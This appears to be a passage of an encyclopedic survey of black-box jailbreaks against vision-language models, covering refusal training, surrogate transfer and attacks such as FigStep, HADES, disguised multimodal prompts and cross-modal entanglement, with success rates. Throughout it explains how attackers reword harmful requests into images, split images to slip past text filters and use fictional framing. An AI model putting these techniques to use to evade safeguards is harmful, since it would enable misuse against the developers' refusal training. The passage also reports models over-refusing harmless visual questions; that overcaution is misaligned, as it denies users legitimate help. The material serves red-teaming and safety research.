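# Black-box jailbreaks of vision-language models

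## Vision-language models, refusals and attacks without access to the weights

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to read scanned documents, operate software from screenshots and describe photographs. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) covers the safety work on the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. It mentions an app for blind and low-vision people whose 16,000 testers were asking for about 25,000 descriptions a day by that September.

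Developers train vision-language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with such a request. Most would-be attackers don't have the model's weights (the numbers set by training that determine how the model responds), because companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish them for their strongest models. These attackers are limited to black-box attacks, which use only the target model's inputs and outputs. They can change or exploit the system prompt, the instructions that a developer or operator places before the user's message. They can also put the request into an image as text or symbols, or use an open model to compute an image that may also work on a closed one. Researchers disagree about how well each of these methods works.

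### From pixels to an answer

Most VLMs combine a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an open example from Alibaba. The vision encoder, a network already trained on many pictures, turns patches of the image into vectors. The connector maps those vectors into the language model's input space. In Qwen3-VL, the connector is a small two-layer network that compresses each two-by-two block of vectors into one "visual token", a vector of the same length as those the language model uses for words. The language model reads the visual and word tokens together and writes the answer one token at a time. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), a paper on how VLMs handle text in pictures, gives a similar description of the older Qwen2.5-VL, which places image vectors next to word vectors in the input and processes them in the same way.

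If $E$ is the vision encoder, $C$ the connector, $I$ the image and $t$ the user's text, the language model computes

$$p(y_k \mid C(E(I)),\, t,\, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})$$

for each next token $y_k$ of the answer. At no point does the picture have to become written words. A filter that checks only the typed text will therefore miss a request that appears in the picture, even though the language model can read it.

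Developers deliberately train models to read text in images. The Qwen Team first trained the connector alone, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images, visual knowledge and text-recognition data, and then trained the vision encoder, connector and language model together on roughly a trillion more. Its data included 30 million images collected for text recognition. Earlier open models integrated vision and language less closely. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023), an early paper on jailbreaks that use text in images, notes that LLaVA-1.5 kept its vision encoder frozen during training and that MiniGPT-4 trained only the connector. By contrast, *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes Qwen3.5 as natively trained on interleaved text, images and video. Results from 2023 often come from language models with a vision encoder added later, and they may not hold for models that learned from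 text and images together.

### Where refusal training acts

In refusal training, a developer trains a model to decline harmful requests, either by imitating example answers or by reinforcement learning from human preferences. In a VLM, the language model writes the answer, so the refusal has to come from it. The language model usually had refusal training before developers added image input, because many of them started with an off-the-shelf model that already refused harmful requests. Gong and colleagues observe that most popular open VLMs of the time were released without a rigorous safety assessment of the complete system.

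OpenAI already included images in its refusal training in 2023, but it made much of that image data from text, partly because the existing collections of harmful requests consisted of text. OpenAI found that GPT-4V refused typed requests as reliably as its text-only base model, so its team could focus on images. GPT-4 picked the two most harmful phrases in each written request, the team replaced each phrase with a picture from the web (a knife in place of a violent verb, say), and human reviewers threw out the poor substitutions. After training on this data, the model refused requests for illicit advice in 97.2% of completions on OpenAI's internal tests.

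Adding vision to a language model can also weaken its existing refusals. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024) found that safety got worse during this adaptation even when all the training data was safe, possibly because the new training disturbed layers involved in safety. Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, blame forgetting during adaptation and the practice of freezing the vision encoder, which leaves the encoder without safety training. However, *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026), a method for making VLMs safer by tuning them on threat-related images, also freezes the encoder and updates only the language model, which is sensible if the decision to refuse forms there.

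Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence on where the decision forms in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*. They built pairs of inputs, one safe and one unsafe, that differ in a single word or one small region of the image. They asked three VLMs for a yes-or-no safety verdict, then copied internal states from the safe run into the unsafe run to see which ones changed the answer. These states were at the edited region in the early layers, at the text after the image in the middle layers, and at the final input token from a certain layer on. A single direction in the model's internal state set the verdict for both kinds of pair, and a direction estimated from images also changed verdicts about words.

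That result is evidence against the idea that images bypass a model's safety mechanisms entirely. A model can still fail to use what it knows about a hazard: in 61 of the 78 cases where a model judged an unsafe image safe, it correctly answered a factual question about the hazard. However, the hazards were everyday ones, such as a red traffic light, and the models were giving an explicit safety judgement, which is related to refusing a malicious user but is not the same task.

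*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested 22 open VLM settings and found that adding a blank image shifted the point at which the model refuses in 17 of them, towards more refusal in some and less in others. Refusals of harmless and harmful requests rose or fell together. This complicates matched comparisons, which test the same request as text and as an image with everything else held fixed. If the text version has no image, part of the difference may come from the mere presence of an image.

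Instructions also affect how readily a model refuses. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) found that models given safety-minded instructions declined visual questions they had answered correctly under default instructions. Suppressing the internal activity related to refusal restored the correct answers, so the models could still interpret the images.

### What counts as a jailbreak

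Gong and colleagues give a formal definition. Take a model $M$ and a query $Q^*$ that the content policy prohibits. An attack turns $Q^*$ into a new query $Q^{\text{jail}}$, which may include an image. Let $O^r(Q, R)$ equal 1 if the response $R$ fulfils the intention behind the query $Q$, and 0 if it does not. The attack is a jailbreak if

$$\Pr[O^r(Q^*, M(Q^{\text{jail}})) = 1] > \Pr[O^r(Q^*, M(Q^*)) = 1].$$

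In words, the disguised query has a better chance of producing a useful, prohibited answer than the plain one.

Both sides of the inequality measure the response against the original request. If the model misreads the picture and answers a different question, the attack has failed, even though the model never refused. The disguised request must also succeed more often than the plain one. A disguised request that succeeds 40% of the time is not a jailbreak if the plain request succeeds half the time, so a success rate for images is hard to interpret without the rate for plain text.

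Nobody has a perfect $O^r$, so researchers use people or other language models to judge the answers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test requests for which the judge counts the attack as a success, and it depends on the judge and the number of attempts.

### Levels of access

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attackers on AI systems by what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can therefore compute gradients, which show how to change each pixel of an image to make a chosen answer more likely. A black-box attacker can only send queries and look at the results, and gray-box attackers fall somewhere between. Query access also varies, since some services return the probability of each word or let the user adjust how randomly the model picks its words. The attacker in Gong and colleagues' work has only one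 turn of conversation, a text reply and perhaps control over a few such settings.

A surrogate model gives an attacker gradients without access to the target's weights. The surrogate is an open model on which the attacker optimises an attack meant for another. In a common form, the attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ to an image $I$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_s(I+\delta,\, t),\, y^*\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

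Here $f_s$ is the surrogate, $t$ the accompanying text and $y^*$ the answer the attacker wants. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the surrogate assigns that answer a low probability, and $\epsilon$ limits how much any pixel can change. (A user attacking a chatbot doesn't need to hide the change and may drop this limit.) The computer works backwards through the surrogate's language model, connector and vision encoder to the pixels, adjusts them slightly, and repeats. This is much easier with pixels than with words, because a pixel's brightness can be changed slightly but a word can only be replaced with another. The attacker then sends the resulting adversarial image to the target.

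The attacker doesn't use the target's gradients and can build the image without querying the target. The attack works only if the target responds to the optimised pixels much as the surrogate did, which is called transfer. NIST cites research in which different models learned overlapping decision boundaries, which would help explain transfer. It also lists the target's own vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity as factors that affect transfer. Some attackers optimise against several surrogates at once so that the result depends less on the quirks of any one of them.

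An attack transfers if it works on models other than the one it was made on, while a universal image works with many different harmful requests. A universal image may work only on the model where the attacker made it, and an image that transfers to ten models may work for only a single request. Attacks that don't rely on altered pixels can also transfer. *VERA-V* (2025), an automated search for attack prompts, optimised its prompts on GPT-4o-mini. Those prompts succeeded 43% of the time on GPT-4o and 66% of the time on the open model InternVL3-8B.

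Attacks through the system prompt need query access at most. A developer who buys access to a model through its API normally writes the system prompt and can put anything there. Someone using a finished chatbot has to override the operator's prompt through user input, or find out what it contains and look for gaps. Users can often extract the prompt; NIST cites work in which a small fixed set of questions extracted more than 60% of prompts for certain models and datasets.

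Attacks that use typographic images, whose relevant content is rendered text, or images with symbols instead of text also require only the ability to query the model. The attacker can prepare the image in advance, but repeated attempts help. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) edited revealing words out of pictures such as book covers and let the models infer what had been there. On Qwen3-VL-235B, this succeeded for 30.6% of requests with one attempt and 51.5% with five.

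Surrogate transfer requires the least access to the target but the most resources, because the attacker needs full access to another model and the computing power to optimise against it. Sources classify the method differently. NIST discusses transfer alongside black-box attacks, while Ye and colleagues mention surrogates under gray-box access, assuming that the attacker knows or can guess the target's architecture.

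### Three goals that are easy to confuse

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants an answer that the developer has tried to withhold by training the model to refuse. NIST calls this goal "misuse enablement."

A misdescription attack instead uses an adversarial image to make the model report content that is not visibly there, such as a cat in a photograph of a dog. This can harm people who rely on the description. Ye and colleagues give the example of a manipulated medical image that leads to a wrong diagnosis. Describing a picture is an ordinary request, so the attack does not have to overcome a refusal. Success against a closed model shows that the pixel changes transferred from the surrogate, but not that the same method could make the model write something it was trained to withhold, which is harder.

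In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page, document or picture that somebody else's model will read. The user is usually the victim. The attacker often has to hide the text from people while keeping it legible to the model, which *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) found difficult. Very small text almost never worked, and text blended into the surrounding pixels succeeded at most 10% of the time. Gong and colleagues describe a "power struggle" between the planted text and the user's own prompt, whereas in a typographic jailbreak both serve the same goal because the same person wrote them.

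The literature does not separate the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection". *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) calls its subject typographic prompt injection, but it tests jailbreaks, because the typed message is an instruction to follow the harmful request in the image. An injected instruction can also contain a jailbreak, when the third party who wrote it wants the user's model to do something it would normally refuse.

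### What researchers disagree about

Some researchers think models are less protected against harmful requests in images than in text. Azulay and colleagues argue that there is a cross-modality alignment gap, meaning that refusal training on text does not carry over when an image expresses the same intent. In their best-known result, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 40.9% of harmful requests written in a code of picture symbols but only 10.7% in a comparable code of made-up words. Others find that strong models resist attacks in images about as well as attacks in text, or better. When Balakrishnan and colleagues rendered existing attack prompts as images, the success rate fell from 36% to 8% on GPT-4o and from 47% to 22% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the small Qwen3-VL-4B did about equally badly with text and images. A third view is that the filters around the model matter more than either result.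 OpenAI was already extracting the text from uploaded images and scoring it for harmful content in 2023, and an output classifier, a separate model that screens the answer before the user sees it, can work whether the request came as text or as an image. In Azulay and colleagues' tests, a small output classifier flagged most of the harmful answers obtained with the picture code. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested their three proprietary models with the provider's guardrails switched off, so the success rates would probably be lower for a product with its filters on.

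## The case that text safety training does not cover images

The argument for a cross-modality alignment gap is that training on image data teaches a VLM what pictures mean but not which ones to refuse, because the data usually contains no harmful requests in pictures paired with refusals. The language model learned to refuse from typed requests, and its refusals depend on the internal states that those requests produce. A picture of the same request may give the model enough to understand it without producing those states, so the model may answer something it would have refused as text. Gong and colleagues describe the visual vectors as "only semantically but not safely aligned" with those for text. The argument applies less to models such as GPT-4V, whose refusal training included images.

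Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh made an early version of this case in *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023). They optimised images so that the vision encoder would produce vectors close to those for harmful content, and paired the images with generic typed prompts. The attack worked on several VLMs that resisted text-only jailbreaks. It needed access to the vision encoder but not to the language model, so it was only partly black-box. A few months later, Gong and colleagues showed that an attacker did not need the optimisation.

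### FigStep

Gong and colleagues released the FigStep attack in 2023 and published it at the AAAI conference in 2025. It relies on three ideas: VLMs can read and follow instructions in an image, refusal training on text doesn't protect them well when they do, and a model is less likely to refuse when it is filling in a piece of writing step by step than when it is answering a direct question. The attacker therefore rewords the forbidden question as the title of an unfinished piece of writing, renders the title as an image, and types a message asking the model to complete what the image shows. The typed message contains nothing harmful and is the same for every request.

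To test FigStep, the team built SafeBench, a set of 500 harmful questions. GPT-4 wrote 50 questions on each of ten topics from OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies, and the researchers checked them by hand. Seven topics are plainly harmful, such as fraud and malware. The other three are legal, financial and health advice, which the policies restrict for different reasons. The team ran the attack five times on each question and counted it as successful if any of the five answers was prohibited. People judged all of the roughly 66,000 answers in the paper's experiments.

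| VLM | Language model inside it | ASR, plain text | ASR, FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Vicuna-1.5-7B | 57.4% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Vicuna-1.5-13B | 45.4% | 88.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Llama-2-Chat-7B | 23.8% | 82.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Vicuna-7B | 50.6% | 68.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Vicuna-13B | 83.4% | 85.2% |
| CogVLM | Vicuna-1.5-7B | 8.2% | 87.0% |
| Average | | 44.8% | 82.5% |

The MiniGPT-4 rows are the most informative because they show the same VLM design with different language models. Meta's Llama-2-Chat had extensive refusal training, and FigStep raised its ASR from 23.8% to 82.6%. The older Vicuna-13B had so little refusal training that MiniGPT-4 already complied with 83.4% of the plain requests, and FigStep added less than two points. This fits an attack that gets around text refusals, which should help most when the model would otherwise refuse. The increase for the Llama-2 version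 was even larger on the seven plainly harmful topics, from 5.1% to 76.9%. On the three advice topics, it had already complied with about two thirds of the typed questions.

CogVLM shows the largest rise, but it is weak evidence for the argument. It handled text-only questions badly and often replied that the image contained no such information, even though there was no image. The researchers counted those replies as harmless, so its text-only figure of 8.2% reflects confusion more than refusal. Without CogVLM, the average still rises substantially, from 52.1% to 81.6%.

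FigStep also did better than jailbreaks designed for text. Gong and colleagues tested it on the Llama-2 version of MiniGPT-4, using 150 questions that had never succeeded as plain text. FigStep succeeded on 82% of the questions about illegal activity, 38% of those about hate speech and 86% of those about malware. The best of five text-only attacks, which wraps the request in nested fictional scenes, succeeded on 52%, 22% and 54%. Another of the five, which uses the model's gradients to optimise a string of extra characters, never exceeded 10%, even with about 128,000 queries. An earlier method that puts only the harmful word or phrase in the picture succeeded on 28%, 18% and 30%. Gong and colleagues conclude that the image has to contain the whole instruction.

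### Looking for the gap inside the model

If images do not produce the states that lead to a refusal, researchers should be able to see this inside the model. Gong and colleagues had GPT-4 write 50 harmless questions on each of the same three topics. They gave the models harmless and harmful questions in three formats: the plain question, a typed version with all of FigStep's wording, and FigStep itself. They took the vector from the model's last layer for each query and plotted these vectors with t-SNE, which reduces long vectors to points on a plane while trying to keep close neighbours together.

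In LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, the harmless and harmful questions formed separate groups in both typed formats but overlapped in the FigStep format. A model whose internal states are much the same for both kinds of question has little to base a refusal on. FigStep's wording can't explain the overlap, because the groups stayed apart when the same wording was typed. However, t-SNE distorts distances, so groups that overlap in a two-dimensional plot may still be separable in the full vectors. In CogVLM the groups overlapped in every format, which the researchers tentatively attribute to how tightly the model couples vision and language.

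Changing a model's internal states gives better evidence than plotting them. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) located the layers where a VLM's refusal mechanism becomes active and found that images and texts with the same meaning produced different states there. Adding the text's averaged states to the image's states at those layers made the models much safer on harmful images. This result is consistent with the argument that the refusal mechanism is intact but images fail to activate it. However, the added states also give the model a text version of the content, so some of the improvement may come from turning an image request back into a text request.

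Later work suggests that text safety training partly carries over to images. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, discussed earlier, found a single internal direction that set safety verdicts for both images and words. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) took directions associated with refusal in text and strengthened them while models processed images and videos. This made the models safer, but the effect varied between models and layers. It also made models refuse harmless inputs, because their internal states for images are offset from those for text, so the method needed a correction for the offset.

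*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports that, across ten models, harmful pictures rarely caused a refusal when the typed question was harmless, but images of harmful text did so in 10–60% of cases. With a neutral typed instruction, refusal rates were 61–100% for harmful text in an image and 10–93% for natural harmful images. The paper attributes this to the model reading the words in an image, which reactivates the refusal mechanism for text. If so, the gap in safety training should be widest for pictures without words and narrowest for typographic images, the kind FigStep uses, so FigStep's success needs some further explanation.

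### Which part of FigStep does the work

The team's ablation, an experiment that removes parts of the attack one at a time, provides much of that explanation. The team used 50 SafeBench questions, five per topic, so each question is worth two percentage points. They tested the 13B version of LLaVA-1.5, the Llama-2 version of MiniGPT-4, and CogVLM.

| What the model received | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | CogVLM |
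|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, typed | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| Reworded title, typed | 16% | 28% | 0% |
| Reworded title and completion request, both typed | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Reworded title as an image, nothing typed | 4% | 34% | 0% |
| Plain question as an image, with a typed request to answer it | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| Full FigStep: title as an image, completion request typed | 92% | 90% | 82% |

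The typed version with the title and completion request contains the same words as the full attack, so the two are nearly matched. Moving the title into an image raised the attack success rate from 60% to 92% on LLaVA and from 30% to 90% on MiniGPT-4. The rise from 0% to 82% on CogVLM is weaker evidence because that model has trouble with text-only input.

But putting a request into an image was not enough. On LLaVA and CogVLM, a plain question in an image succeeded less often than the same question typed. On MiniGPT-4, it did only eight points better, a difference of four questions. The framing also mattered. On LLaVA, the rewording and completion request together added 28 points when everything was typed, but 92 points when the harmful words were in the image. Gong and colleagues think a direct question triggers refusals more easily than an unfinished task does, even in an image. Some of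 the low scores may also come from models that didn't understand what to do with the picture, since the ASR does not distinguish a refusal from a confused answer.

The typed versions also came with no image, and adding any image can change how readily a model refuses. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, using 750 harmful instructions of their own. Attaching a blank image to a typed instruction raised the ASR from 26.1% to 54.1% on the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5. Much of FigStep's 32-point advantage on LLaVA could therefore come from the presence of any image. On MiniGPT-4 with Llama-2, a blank image raised the ASR only from 2.8% to 8.8%, which is far too little to explain a jump from 30% to 90%. MiniGPT-4 is therefore the FigStep paper's best evidence for the gap, since it also had real refusal training and could handle typed requests.

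*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* also found that photographs and blank images shift a given model's refusal threshold in the same direction, while extra text of the same length mostly has no such effect. A fair test of FigStep on a new model would therefore attach an irrelevant image to the typed version. Newer models can still show some gap between text and images. In *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026), three reasoning VLMs with typed safety guidance had ASRs of 0%, 25.3% and 2% for harmful text, against 51.5%, 39.2% and 21% for the image version.

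### MM-SafetyBench and the choice of image

In *MM-SafetyBench*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) observed that a model is more likely to answer a harmful question when the attached picture is relevant to it. They paired 300 harmful questions with either a relevant picture from a web search or a random one. With random pictures, LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to about 5% of the questions on illegal activity and 2% of those on hate speech. Relevant pictures raised these rates considerably. The team hypothesized that a relevant picture activates the parts of the model that developers trained on image data without refusals, while an irrelevant one leaves the language model to determine the response.

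Their benchmark has 1,680 questions across 13 scenarios. Each question is paired with three images, making 5,040 pairs. Stable Diffusion generates the first image from the question's key phrase, the second shows the phrase as text, and the third combines the two. In all three cases, the typed question refers to the image instead of naming the harmful thing.

On the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5, the average ASR was 41.0% for text alone, 45.4% with the generated picture, 71.5% with the typographic image and 72.1% with both. The 13B version showed almost the same pattern. These averages understate the effect of the typographic image, because five of the scenarios concern politics, government decisions or professional advice, where 79–95% of the model's answers to the typed questions already counted as unsafe. Across the other eight scenarios, the average was about 11% for text alone, 16% with the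 generated picture and 55% with the typographic image.

Relevance alone therefore doesn't explain much. A generated picture is also relevant, but it added only about five points, while the written phrase added 44. One likely reason is that many key phrases are hard to draw, so the picture conveys the request less clearly than the words do. However, the benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of the image, because its text-only baseline names the harmful thing directly, and it has no text-only version that keeps the indirect wording and supplies the phrase separately.

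Liu and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 still refused most questions when they were paired with random photographs. This is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' finding that a blank image doubled the attack success rate on the same model. The two teams used different questions and judges, which could explain the disagreement.

Some of the 12 models that Liu and colleagues tested on the full benchmark looked safe only because they weren't capable enough to follow the harmful request. They misread the text in the image, or described the picture when the user had asked for something else. The team therefore measured how often models refused as well as how often they gave harmful answers. LLaVA-1.5 seldom refused and was easy to attack. IDEFICS, another open VLM, mostly avoided harm by writing irrelevant text. None of the models combined a low ASR with a high refusal rate. A model that becomes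 better at reading images could therefore become less safe, at least until its refusal training improves too.

If the gap comes from missing image data, safety training that includes images should work better than text-only safety training. *VLSBench* (2024) found that it did on MM-SafetyBench, but attributes the difference to the benchmark's repetitive wording. Most of the benchmark's questions mention the image in similar phrases, which text-only training data lacks. Models trained with images may have learned to refuse questions worded that way without becoming much better at recognising harm in pictures.

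### Attacks that split, disguise and distract

FigStep's images show the harmful words legibly, and stronger models often detect them. On the smaller set of 50 questions, it raised the ASR from 18% to 34% on GPT-4V and from 28% to 48% on GPT-4o. Gong and colleagues then cut the image of the harmful phrase into pieces that are meaningless separately and prompted the model to put them back together. This version reached 70% on GPT-4V and 62% on GPT-4o. They designed it to get past OpenAI's filter for text in images, so the improvement is evidence about the filter as well as the model's refusal training.

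HADES, an attack by Li and colleagues, uses images in three stages. It first moves the harmful keyword from the typed instruction into a typographic image and replaces it with a reference to that image. It then adds a generated picture of the harmful subject, which a language model makes more extreme over several rounds. Finally, it adds an adversarial image that the attacker optimises to make the target model begin its answer by agreeing. This last stage needs the target model's gradients, so the team could run it only on open models.

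Li and colleagues started by measuring how vision training affects safety. MiniGPT-4 and MiniGPT-v2 both contain Llama-2-Chat, but only MiniGPT-v2's training changed the language model. With harmful pictures attached, the attack success rate was 23.5% for MiniGPT-4 and 43.9% for MiniGPT-v2. Li and colleagues conclude that the more vision training changes a language model, the more it weakens the model's refusals. This fits the earlier evidence that adding vision weakens refusals, and the effect could occur alongside the mismatch between image and text states.

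The stages of HADES affected models differently. The baseline paired the original typed instruction with a typographic image of its keyword. Replacing the keyword in the typed instruction with a reference to the image raised the ASR from 34.4% to 51.3% on Google's Gemini Pro Vision, and adding the harmful picture raised it to 71.6%. On GPT-4V, the corresponding rates were 1.7%, 3.2% and 15.1%. On LLaVA-1.5, hiding the keyword lowered the ASR from 65.6% to 58.1%, because the model read images poorly and already rarely refused typed instructions. Adding the harmful picture then raised it to 78.5%, and adding the adversarial image raised it to 90.3%. Li and colleagues expect attacks of this kind to become more effective as models get better at reading images.

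The generated picture in HADES makes the harmful subject more obvious. In *Jailbreak Large Vision-Language Models Through Multi-Modal Linkage*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) instead try to hide it, because they argue that advanced models refuse when harmful content is too exposed. Their attack disguises the text in the image with a simple transformation or code, and the typed message explains how to recover it. The attack also sets the task in a fictional story, since neutral instructions often produced warnings and ethical advice even when the model didn't refuse outright.

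The attack was tested on four commercial models with no system prompt. On SafeBench, the best of its four main disguises succeeded 97.8% of the time on GPT-4o, compared with 33.0% for FigStep, and 97.0% on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 39.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more resistant, but the success rate was still 69.4%, compared with 16.6% for FigStep. Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max was already vulnerable to FigStep, which succeeded 92.6% of the time.

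The story accounts for much of the high ASR on GPT-4o. In an ablation, the disguise alone raised the ASR from FigStep's 34.0% to 75.2%, the story alone raised it to 89.8%, and all the parts together raised it to 97.6%. Fictional framing is also common in text-only jailbreaks, and the ablation didn't include a version with the request typed as text. The ablation is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o was vulnerable to the combination, but it provides little evidence about whether the image was necessary.

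Wang, He and colleagues extended the argument to video in *Breaking Multimodal LLM Safety via Video-Driven Prompting* (CVPR 2026), reasoning that developers have less safety data for video than for images. In two Qwen models, they found that harmful requests shown as video produced internal states closer to those produced by harmless requests than the same requests shown as single images did. The closer the states were, the less likely the model was to begin with a refusal, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.85 in magnitude.

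One attack shows several rewordings of a request as the frames of a short typographic video, choosing the frames whose image vectors most resemble those of harmless questions. Its average attack success rate across VideoLLaMA2, Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash was 36.4%, compared with 25.9% for FigStep and 4.5% for a typed request with an ordinary picture attached. Repeating the FigStep image as a video gave 28.6%, so switching from image to video added less than three points by itself. Most of the advantage over FigStep came from the varied frames and the new instructions.

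Yan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Red-teaming the Multimodal Reasoning*, argue that models now recognise harmful content within a text or an image but can miss an intention that appears only in the combination of the two. This differs from the weakness Gong and colleagues described, because a model with equally good refusal training for text and images could still miss the combined meaning. The paper's attack, cross-modal entanglement, rewrites a request as a chain of neutral factual descriptions, moves some of the objects into an innocent-looking picture, and replaces their names with references to places in it. It then presents the task as a test with marking criteria, which pushes the model towards a detailed answer.

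The attack was tested on nine models. On five of them, with 50 questions and up to five attempts at each, its success rate averaged 94%, ranging from 84% on Claude Haiku 4.5 to 100% on GLM-4.5V and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. An older attack, designed to distract the model with visual clutter, succeeded only 24% of the time on the same five. Another, which divides the harmful meaning between text and image, averaged 56% but ranged from 90% on Llama 4 Maverick to 4% on Claude Haiku 4.5, so the success of one way of splitting a request on one model is a poor guide to how another model will respond.

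Yan and colleagues also tested the parts of their attack separately on GPT-4.1. The complete attack succeeded 96% of the time. The most effective single part was the neutral rewriting, which uses only text and succeeded 66% of the time. Moving objects into a picture without that rewriting succeeded 42% of the time, and the test scenario alone succeeded 24% of the time.

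## Whether moving a request into an image still helps on recent models

Many of the attacks described so far both reword a request and put part of it into an image, so their success rates don't show how much the image contributed. Two of the 2026 papers introduced earlier compare text and image versions of the same requests. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that images made attacks weaker on some models, while Azulay and colleagues found that images could make them stronger.

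### Existing jailbreaks as text and as images

Balakrishnan and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from SALAD-Bench, a public collection of harmful requests, and sent each one to four models. They typed the prompt in one version and rendered it as black text on a white image in the others, using twelve font sizes and a short typed message telling the model to follow the image. GPT-4o judged the answers and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained anything useful to someone with harmful intentions, even alongside warnings.

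| Input | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |
| Image, 6px font | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Image, 8px font | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| Image, 10px font | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| Image, 20px font | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| Image, 28px font | 5.7% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 46.0% |

Requests in images did not succeed more often than requests in text on any of the four models, at any font size. The drop from text to images was largest on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Mistral-Large-3, the best success rate with images was 75.5%, about ten points below text, and on Qwen3-VL-4B the difference was less than a point.

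However, each prompt already contained a jailbreak designed for typed text, and some of those jailbreaks depend on the exact characters. In 229 of the prompts, the jailbreak was GCG, which adds a string of odd-looking characters optimised against a language model. An image of that string gives the model different vectors from the typed string, so there is little reason to expect the optimisation to keep working. On GPT-4o, GCG prompts succeeded 76.4% of the time as text and 4.9% as images. They account for more than half of the successes lost on GPT-4o by switching to images.

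The GCG prompts explain only part of the drop. Without them, the success rate still falls from about 23% to 8% on GPT-4o and from about 43% to 20% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the remaining prompts are jailbreaks in ordinary language, whose meaning should survive in an image. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an attacker gains nothing by taking a screenshot of a text jailbreak, but weaker evidence about attacks such as FigStep, which reword the request to suit an image.

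The typed prompts also came without an image, which matters for the near-tie on Qwen3-VL-4B. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* found that adding a blank image raised the same model's refusal rate from 94.0% to 97.6% for harmful requests, and from 46.9% to 61.3% for harmless requests that sound risky. If adding an image had the same effect in Balakrishnan and colleagues' test, moving the words into the image must have helped the attacker enough to offset it.

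### Legibility and embedding distance

Success rates rose steeply as the font size increased from 6px to 10px, then hardly changed even when the text became almost three times as large. Balakrishnan and colleagues conclude that the models begin to read the text reliably at about 8–10px.

They also looked for a way to predict an attack's success without querying the target. A multimodal embedding model turns text and images into vectors, and aims to give a text and an image with the same meaning similar vectors. For a prompt $p$ and its image $I$, the paper measures

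$$d(p,I) = \left\| \frac{v(I)}{\|v(I)\|} - \frac{u(p)}{\|u(p)\|} \right\|_2,$$

where $v(I)$ is the image's vector and $u(p)$ is the text's. Both vectors have length 1 after the division, so $d^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. A distance of 0 means that they point the same way, and a distance of about 1.41 means that they are at right angles. With an embedding model called JinaCLIP, the average distance fell from 1.265 at 6px to 1.090 at 28px.

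Success rates were higher at shorter distances. Across the twelve font sizes, the correlation between distance and success rate ranged from −0.71 to −0.80 with JinaCLIP, depending on the target, and from −0.81 to −0.93 with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Embedding.

These correlations may reflect little more than whether the models could read the text. Each one uses twelve data points, and the 6px and 8px images have both the longest distances and the lowest success rates. Without those two sizes, the paper's figures give JinaCLIP correlations of +0.21 for GPT-4o, −0.13 for Mistral-Large-3, −0.57 for Qwen3-VL-4B and +0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so on Claude, success tends to rise with distance once the text is readable.

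Balakrishnan and colleagues also distorted the images. Larger distances again went with lower success rates, mainly because heavy blur and similar damage increased the distance and made the attacks fail. But a 30° rotation of the text and a moderate blur produced similar distances (1.150 and 1.162), and on Mistral-Large-3 the rotation cut the success rate from 74.5% to 37.7% while the blur left it at 73.5%. Distance didn't identify the most effective type of jailbreak either. Prompts from GPTFuzz, a program that generates variations on jailbreak templates, had the shortest average distance of the four types, but none of them worked on GPT-4o as images. Prompts from TAP, in which a language model keeps revising the attack, were further from their text and succeeded 38.4% of the time. Embedding distance therefore roughly indicates whether a model can read an image, but it is a poor predictor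 of whether the model will refuse the request.

### Four visual encodings and their text versions

Azulay and colleagues tested less direct ways of putting a request into an image. They used 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and built text versions of their visual attacks for comparison.

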